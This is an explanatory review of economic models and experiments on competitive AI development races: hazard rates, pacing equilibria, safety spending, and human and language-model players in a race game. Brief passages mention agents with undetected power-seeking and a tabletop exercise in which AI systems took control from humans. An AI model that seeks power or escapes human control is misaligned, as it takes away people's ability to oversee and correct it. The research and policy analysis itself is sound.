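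The Cold War provides examples of both dangers. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because they mostly show countries building faster rather than less safely.

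### If a losing team can cause the disaster

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits a race to a single breakthrough better than it fits competition over AI agents. Competing firms have agents in use at the same time, and a firm in second or third place could release a dangerous one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the overall level of safety depend partly on the loser. In one example, two teams have no information about their capabilities, e = 1 and μ = 1, and the best score always wins. If only the winner's precautions count, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. If the loser's count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. At this level of enmity, a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and when the loser's count equally, the winner's precautions control only half of the danger. Each team therefore takes fewer precautions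 and relies more on the other's. The risk also rises in the other information cases, although for public information this result comes from simulations. The original model seems to understate the risk by leaving out the loser's precautions.

### If safety does not always cost speed

In the original model, a developer gives up one unit of score for every unit of safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead lets developers buy as much computing power as they want and divide it between performance and safety. The difficulty of the trade-off depends on a number, θ (theta), which measures how much more safety work a better-performing system needs. Better performance makes safety no harder to achieve if θ is zero, and easier if θ is negative.

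The value of θ determines whether cheaper computing power is dangerous. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both. Performance rises by 41%. At θ = 0.5 the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, but at θ = 2 they fall by 29%, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for how much harder the system has become to make safe. When identical developers choose their own budgets in the model, cheaper computing power also reduces safety only if θ is high enough. The threshold is 1 in this example and α/β in general, where α measures how quickly safety grows with the computing power used for it and β does the same for performance.

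The danger of a close race also depends on θ. If θ is high, helping the weaker developer catch up is worse for safety than giving the same help to the stronger one, as the original model suggests. If θ is low enough, the opposite is true, because developers that give up little by being safe can compete closely without cutting corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, this reversal happens only if θ is below −1, so the original result is fairly robust in that case.

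Helping the more careful developer can also make disaster more likely. Its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the added risk can outweigh the benefit of the careful developer's safety spending. A very large subsidy to one developer does make disaster unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win a fixed prize. If better performance were valuable in itself, the developer might keep pursuing it even without competition. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so the results are not mathematically proven.

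For AI agents, θ is probably low for faults that customers notice and higher for power-seeking that no test has revealed. The original model therefore fits protection against power-seeking better.

### If rivals can share the prize or respond to each other

Only one team can win the race, but coming second can still have value, and the model's measure of enmity already accounts for this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to study a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose μ = 1, e = 1 and the winner gives away half of those profits. If the firms value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity effectively halves and the risk falls from 67% to 42%. If they consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk falls only to about 49%. If they consider them worthless, the risk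 doesn't change. Sharing the prize can therefore reduce the danger but not remove it, and a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might break its promise.

The assumption that each team decides only once matters more. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that developers in such a race cannot watch one another and coordinate. The conditional developers in Han and colleagues' model can respond to a rival, and they keep long races safe but not short ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes how states choose when to deploy a risky technology. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits unless it catches up with the leader. Enmity and the closeness of the race therefore still matter when rivals choose their timing. But a leader that can see its rival holding back may no longer need to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against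 Catastrophe* (2026), firms that can slow down and speed up again sometimes restrain themselves without any agreement.

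## When rivals slow down without being forced to

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real developers can change course during a race. They can pause a training run and resume it, or end a slowdown if no rival joins in. A developer that speeds up therefore has to consider how its rivals will respond. If a disaster would ruin all of them, each also benefits when another slows down.

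Time also affects how much danger a decision creates. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1% a month, the chance of a disaster within a year is about 11%, slightly less than 12% because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over five years the chance is about 45%. Two years at 1% a month are about as dangerous as one year at 2% a month, so a slowdown that only spreads the same danger over a longer period does not make a disaster less likely. A slowdown helps if people use the extra time to learn how to make the technology safer.

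### Waiting to understand a technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is about when competing states deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. New technology is often most dangerous when it is first used. For example, during the Second World War, the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets, and aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people.

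The model has two states, each with a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period a state has some chance of reaching the next level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing to a rival lowers a state's payoff by e, which measures enmity as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

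Suppose both states are at level 2. If either deploys the weaker version, there is a 50% chance that the race ends immediately, including a 1% chance that it ends in disaster. A state that waits has a 50% chance of mastering the technology first, so it expects to lose half of its enmity, e. If it deploys and the race ends, there is a 2% chance that a disaster ended it. Waiting is therefore better only if half of e is at most 0.02, so e must be 0.04 or less. If the chance of disaster were 10%, the states would wait at any enmity up to 0.4, provided that the most powerful version was not a better gamble. States wait when the danger is large compared with their dislike of losing, so a small danger may not stop them from deploying.

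A state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is even with its rival. At level 1 it has no weaker version to fall back on, and it barely understands anything it deploys. It still waits if its technology is weak or enmity is moderate, but if enmity is high and the technology has a good chance of working, it takes the risk and deploys. The leader may then deploy sooner too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the overall danger falls.

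A closer rival makes the leader less safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but can make states more cautious in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The results differ because states in the second model can wait for better knowledge, and a state that is level has a fair chance of winning if it waits. Helping a laggard isn't always safer, though, because a state too weak to be a threat becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, and more cautious only when it draws level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think that reducing enmity may be a better policy, because more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

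Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, the safest equilibrium is for both states to wait, and to deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. The draft's numbers then imply an overall risk of about 4%. If safety research lowers the risk of each deployment to 16%, neither state waits, and the implied overall risk rises to about 17%. Once the states are deploying the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

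These results hold up fairly well when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. However, both states in the model always know how dangerous each version is, while a developer may not know this about its agent.

### Pacing two firms

Fudenberg and Koh also let rivals respond to each other, but their firms can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a year of racing adds one unit to its capability.

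The danger depends on a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. This threshold rises at a speed g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety keeps up with firms that develop at half speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

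Each extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance. If each advances by one unit a year, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year.

Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold, g is 0.5 and α − β is 10% a year. If they race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster ends them. If they pace themselves, developing only as fast as the threshold rises, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth. A constant hazard of 5% a year reduces the expected value of future profits by exactly as much as that extra growth adds. Both firms prefer pacing if the hazard is higher than this. The general condition is:

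effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here 1 − g is the speed the firms give up by pacing, and α − β is the profit growth they lose for each unit of speed given up. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the real hazard, which may rise during the race.

When the annual hazard is below 5%, pacing cannot last in this example, because each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet even a 4% annual hazard adds up to about a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms race because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would pace themselves at lower hazards.

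Suppose α is 30% and β is 20%. When both firms slow to half speed, each loses 15 points of growth from its own slower progress but gets 10 back because its rival is slower too, for a net loss of 5. A leader that slows alone loses the full 15. At a hazard between 5% and 15% a year, pacing is therefore possible but not certain, because each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. Above 15%, a leader would rather slow down even if its rival kept going, so pacing is still an equilibrium but racing by both firms at all times is not.

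| Effective hazard in the example | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

Even a small loss from slowing alone can prevent restraint. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, ends up with only about 1.5% less value than if it had raced throughout. That loss is enough to make it race from the start, although both firms would prefer lasting restraint.

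### How pacing starts and what can upset it

If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it slows down while the other races to catch up, and then both keep to the threshold. The leader may be willing to give up its lead because slowing down leads to lasting safety, whereas if it never slows, it will face a racing rival and a growing risk of disaster.

Pacing is harder to start once capability is above the threshold, because the existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. Suppose the hazard is a constant 10% a year and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. Tied firms in the example will then pause only if safety can catch up within a little over three years. If catching up would take longer, racing is worth more to them than remaining exposed to the hazard without growing, even though they would have paced themselves had they started at the threshold.

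Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because the firms give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 2% instead of 5%, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 6% instead of 15%. More patient firms are at least as likely to hold back as less patient ones, especially if the hazard grows during a race, because they care more about the dangerous later years. Even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do, they may still race if the hazard rises gradually from zero above the threshold, because they pull ahead of the research slowly and the danger stays low for a long time.

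A lower hazard can also set off a race. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 6% a year and the firms are pacing themselves, so nobody is in danger. If an invention reduces the hazard to 3%, both firms will race, and the chance of disaster within ten years will rise from zero to about 26%. Safety research that raises the threshold does not have this effect.

The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever departs from it. But firms that respond to each other's past behaviour may also cooperate in unsafe ways, because they cooperate for profit and the most profitable arrangement may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, both firms earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing.

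The model leaves out several difficulties that real developers face. It has only two firms, and both know where the threshold is. Neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it, and a follower's own system never adds to the danger. If firms disagreed about how far safety research had got, each might think that it was keeping to the threshold and that the other was racing.

### Hidden progress

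Pacing also depends on firms noticing when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm's internal models become visible, and start to earn money and create risk, only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, it has a lead that the rival cannot close.

With the same figures for profits and discounting, and g at 0.5, pacing can last at a hazard of 6% a year only if the delay is at most about one year. At 5.5% the limit is about six months. At 10% it is almost six years, because a secret race becomes too dangerous to be worth much. Below 5%, pacing fails however short the delay, and above 15% it can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint attractive.

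This result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' case for secrecy because, in their model, teams cannot respond when a rival cuts corners. If firms can respond, knowing about a rival's progress makes a secret race less profitable.

Outside evaluators working inside a firm could report on its progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with the call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down, and they argue that firms can benefit from committing to such reporting. Their model may understate the case for it because it treats systems that a firm uses internally as harmless.

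### How far three labs might slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a coordinated pace. Its model follows three AI companies from when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to use for improving its AI. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

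A lab creates danger both by running a powerful system and by training a more powerful one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it lowers the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower labs therefore know more about safety at each stage, but they also spend longer there.

In the baseline case, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and complete the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that binds all three labs to the same research share, set to maximise their combined profits. Under that rule, the labs take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%.

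Under the common rule, the labs spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. They still finish because their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it is more computing power than the 50% they would have spent at the start of a race.

A rule this strict would be hard to keep up for almost six years, and customers would have to wait much longer for better systems. A rule that may delay the labs by no more than 12 months can, at best, reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a large improvement, but most of the benefit in the main comparison comes from much longer delays.

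### The contest and the externality

Gan traces the gap between racing and the common rule to two causes. The first is a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. The second is an externality. When a lab slows down, it makes a catastrophe less likely for all three labs but counts only the benefit to itself.

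A racing lab that delays release by a month loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% because its profits arrive later and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the safety benefit, so it accepts the delay only if the total benefit to the three labs is worth about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the delay doesn't make a rival more likely to win and all of the benefit counts, so 0.25% is enough. The next table shows how the labs behave with and without each cause.

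| Contest for the prize | Externality | Benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | No | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| No | No | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab counts only a third of the safety benefit, so the 2.5% loss from falling behind in the contest affects its decision three times as much as it would if the lab counted the whole benefit. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

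The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8%, and the contest's average contribution falls to 44%. The contest's importance is therefore much less certain than it appears from the 91% figure.

The inputs are uncertain too. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan took them from the group's worked example, and he also used a figure from the group to estimate how much safety research helps. He then assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. So the model shows only that if real labs race this fast in such a dangerous period, impatience and the externality alone are not enough to explain it. It cannot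 show that they race because of a prize.

This method fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of the contest makes labs settle on a 50% research share. The same total danger spread over fewer months makes each month more dangerous, and labs that slow down spend longer in those conditions. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, labs race as fast as they can. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality would then push labs past 50% without any contest. Doubling the period to 36 months changes the results much less, and the chance of catastrophe under a common rule is then about 4%.

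Requiring safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk less than it might seem. If all three labs had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety research, racing labs would spend the remaining 75% on capability and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule that set the same safety share and also limited speed. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

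In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs didn't speed up. But they do, so the risk falls only to 66%. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, people use some of the added safety to take more risk, but here more productive research still leaves everyone safer.

### More competitors

In Gan's baseline, adding a lab makes the others hurry, because each faces one more rival for the prize and accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard. Two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs devote 50%, and four devote the maximum of 95%, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share. But if each extra lab adds its own hazard, labs sometimes do less research as their number grows, though the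 total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

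When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra money on safety, but more dangerous if there are more firms than that.

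*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. If a catastrophe would ruin both countries whoever caused it, each would suffer the same loss whether it goes first or second, so the danger gives neither a reason to wait. But this follows only if a country cannot make the catastrophe less likely by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can do so, both by staying below the threshold and by giving its rival a reason to stay there too. The prospect of a shared disaster can therefore lead to restraint or to fatalism, depending on whether the rival would also hold back.

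### Sharing research and slowing down alone

Gan finds that if every lab published all of its capability research immediately, labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would too, because each lab's research would speed up the shared technology for everyone, and the lab would weigh all the danger this added against its own gain from finishing sooner.

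As Gan acknowledges, real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that publishes after a few months keeps a head start and can hold back its most valuable results. Foreign rivals could also use the published research, a possibility the model does not include. Publishing only how capable a system is, as an outside evaluator might, would show rivals a lead without giving them the means to close it.

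If only one lab slows down, the benefit is much smaller. Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of the drop when the same limit binds all three labs.

The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. In the baseline, they would not react to a very small slowdown by one lab, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find, according to UChicago Harris, that when one firm convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

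Neither result captures what a lab could gain by slowing down first and staying slow only if others follow. Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period, so a lab that slows down cannot speed up again if the others ignore it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab can speed up again, and the threat of doing so may be enough to keep a rival at the same pace. To use this threat, a real developer would need to see quickly whether its rivals had slowed down, and to be close enough to the safety threshold for the wait to be worthwhile.

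## How people behave in experimental races

Real people may not behave like the developers in most models of AI races, who either work out their best choice or copy whatever has worked for others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a race game for money. The game was a version of the one in Han's earlier work on how unsafe development spreads.

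The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so races averaged nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, an unsafe move also earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 unit against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one.

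Unsafe moves could hurt a player only at the end of the race, when a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 90% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback.

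### Why one unsafe move is tempting

If two players make only safe moves for nine rounds, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of about 110 units. Even under the 90% maximum, one unsafe move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

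If the rival always plays unsafe, a player who always plays safe earns only 5.4 units. If the player also always plays unsafe, the two tie, which is worth about 61 units on average under the 10% maximum, 27 under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum. So in all three groups, a player facing such a rival earns more by playing unsafe. Yet under the two higher maximums, both players would earn much more if both stayed safe than if both played unsafe.

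As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny difference in safety can decide the race. But here the players have equal ability, so whoever makes more unsafe moves always wins.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them and the planned tests before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, to predict how often people played unsafe.

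Neither prediction held. People played unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their play.

The researchers added the group with the 10% maximum after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. That group played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the new group also had a different mix of people. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and that allow for the links between paired players' choices.

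People therefore reacted far less to the risk than a player who calculated the payoffs would. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. If players reliably copy these strategies, nearly everyone plays unsafe under the 10% and 60% maximums and nearly everyone plays safe under the 90% maximum. To fit the experimental results, the researchers had to assume that players often choose at random and have only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies. The model can then match the averages, but this is weak evidence that it captures how people decided.

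### Copying a rival and falling behind

The better-known results come from exploratory analyses, which researchers choose after seeing at least some of the data. Such results deserve less weight and are best treated as predictions to test in the next experiment, because a researcher who looks at enough patterns will find some that are due to chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

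The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The clearest result is that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is about 0.61, which means the odds were about 1.8 times higher. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after the opponent played safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent played unsafe.

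This result is unlikely to be a fluke (p = 0.002), but its size is uncertain. The researchers had originally planned a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. With that regression, the odds are only about 1.3 times higher, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The adjustment may overcorrect, because copying also makes the players in a pair behave alike. Since nobody controlled the opponents' moves, the data cannot show how much of the pattern is copying. An experiment in which a computer chose the opponent's moves at random could measure that.

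The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, when both players chose safe in the previous round, each step a player is ahead lowers their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

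Falling behind could still have a real effect that these numbers don't show. A player can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many of the most reckless people. This would make leading seem to encourage unsafe play more than it does.

The rules also give trailing players a special reason to play unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose earns an extra 1.4 units with every unsafe move and takes no risk. A real developer in second place can still suffer a setback.

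### Gambling from behind in other contests

Earlier tournament experiments also support the idea that people who trail take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han report in their review of this research that people often take greater risks when doing so can improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, and when more of the reward goes to the winner.

Suppose a contestant is 10 points behind with one turn left, and the leader has already finished. A safe play adds 5 points and is certain to lose. A gamble that adds or subtracts 15 points with equal chance wins half the time. The gamble gives a lower average score, but the score matters only if it is the highest. If second place paid nearly as well as first, the contestant would have little reason to gamble.

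This fits the theoretical result that developers accept more risk when second place is worth less. But behaviour in the tournament research also varies with the rules of the contest, the contestant's gender and whether the contestant won or lost before. Few of these experiments resemble a technology race in which each risky move speeds a player up but also makes a later setback more likely. A failed gamble in an ordinary tournament leaves the contestant with a low score, which is no worse than losing by a little, while a developer's failed gamble may do damage far beyond losing the race.

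### Language models in the same race

If language models played the race as people do, researchers could use them to run many more experiments at low cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study is not an independent check on their work.

In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

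The models also reacted to risk in different ways. For people, the next table leaves out the first round.

| Player | Unsafe moves, 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

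Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing unsafe almost every time under the 10% maximum and almost never under the 90% maximum. Its 33% average therefore doesn't reflect its behavior in either case.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but seems to have based its choices on different things. Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to test how well various facts about the race predicted the next move. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The statistical model predicted even people's moves poorly. Given one unsafe choice and one safe choice, it gave the unsafe one the higher score 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

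People also varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play, and the human players showed all 11. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, in which both sides began with safe moves. A simulation that used one model for every developer would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

It is also unclear how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the game, because Pham and colleagues did not give them the comprehension test they gave a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would affect the race only 22% of the time. The seven larger models may have done better.

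For most models, instructions had a much larger effect than the rules. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, differences in measured risk tolerance had almost no effect. These results are not quite comparable, since the models received an instruction and the people did not, but they suggest that the outcome of a simulated race may mostly reflect how its designers described the players.

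Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Theoretical models usually predict more risk as the number of rivals grows. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. However, the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence against the theory.

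### Role-play exercises

Role-play exercises include much of what the paired game leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to develop advanced AI. Players in such exercises can bargain, make threats and propose agreements, and they face crises without a predefined table of payoffs.

The design of Intelligence Rising makes its results harder to interpret. The exercise places players in conditions that resemble a race, so it is no surprise if they race. It also aims partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may lead players to look for such risks. The exercise can help people notice a problem they had overlooked, such as how an agreement might break down, but it cannot show how likely the problem is.

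Two sessions of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project show how much the outcome can depend on the roles. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humans kept control. In the other, China was the unusually competent and worried government, while the AI companies and other players behaved roughly as the participants expected them to in reality. The AI systems won easily. A plausible reason for the difference is that China had less leverage over the leading developers than the United States did. These were single sessions, though, and their outcomes depended on what the participants found believable.

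### From players to developers

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment does not measure race pressure directly, because every participant had a rival. Competition in the game gives players strong reasons to play unsafe, but some may have done so out of curiosity, confusion or a preference for the larger payment in each round.

The stakes were also much lower than in a real race. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. People can easily be reckless with such small sums, and executives might take far more care when their company or their lives are at risk. But executives who expect to gain billions or shape the future may also feel much more pressure to win. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

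In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, which removed one reason for players to seek an agreement. The game also did not let them talk, so they could not have made one. It had no regulators, employees or insurers to object to an unsafe move.

Unlike developers, the players knew the exact risk and saw every move their rival made. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress can support restraint, yet the players made unsafe moves more than half the time. This does not refute the model, because the experimental race was short and a small lead won the whole prize.

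The most useful result for real developers is probably that people tended to copy their rival's last move. People often do this in other repeated games too, so the finding does not rest on this experiment alone. If executives respond in the same way, a competitor that visibly cuts its testing short could lead others to do the same, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed. But people were also more likely to play safe after their opponent had done so.

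## The argument that a less careful rival will do it anyway

Even a developer that cares only about public safety can persuade itself to release an agent early. It may reason that a less careful competitor will soon deploy a similar agent anyway, so the world will be safer if its own agent comes first. Firms reason this way about each other, and some Americans reason this way about China.

The argument has four premises:

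1. A rival will soon deploy a comparable agent, whatever the firm does.
2. The rival's agent will be more dangerous than the firm's.
3. If the firm deploys, its agent will displace the rival's or make it safer.
4. The firm's release will not make the rival hurry.

### How often the firm has to displace its rival

Releasing an agent that is safer than a rival's can still increase the total risk if the rival deploys anyway. Suppose a careful firm's agent has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has an independent 20% chance. If only the rival deploys, the risk is 20%. If both deploy, the risk rises to 28%, because the chance that neither agent causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

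The release lowers the risk only if it often stops the rival from deploying. If the firm displaces its rival with probability d, the overall risk is:

risk = d × 10% + (1 − d) × 28%

This is below 20% only if d is above about 44%. In general, the threshold for d is the odds of a disaster from the firm's agent divided by the odds of one from the rival's. Here those odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the threshold is 1/9 divided by 1/4, or about 44%. If the firm's agent carried a risk of only 5%, displacing the rival about 21% of the time would be enough.

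The next table shows what happens to the threshold when a premise is only partly true.

| Change to the example | How often the firm must displace its rival |
|---|---|
| No change | 44% |
| The rival has an 80% chance of deploying | 58% |
| The rival has a 50% chance of deploying | Even 100% only breaks even |
| The firm's agent carries a 15% risk | 71% |
| A rival that still deploys hurries, raising its risk to 25% | 56% |
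| The rival has an 80% chance of deploying, and hurrying raises its risk to 25% | 67% |

### Whether the premises hold

The hardest premise to defend is that a careful firm's release will displace a less careful rival's. A firm that comes second in the AI market usually still sells its product. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, so neither has kept the other out.

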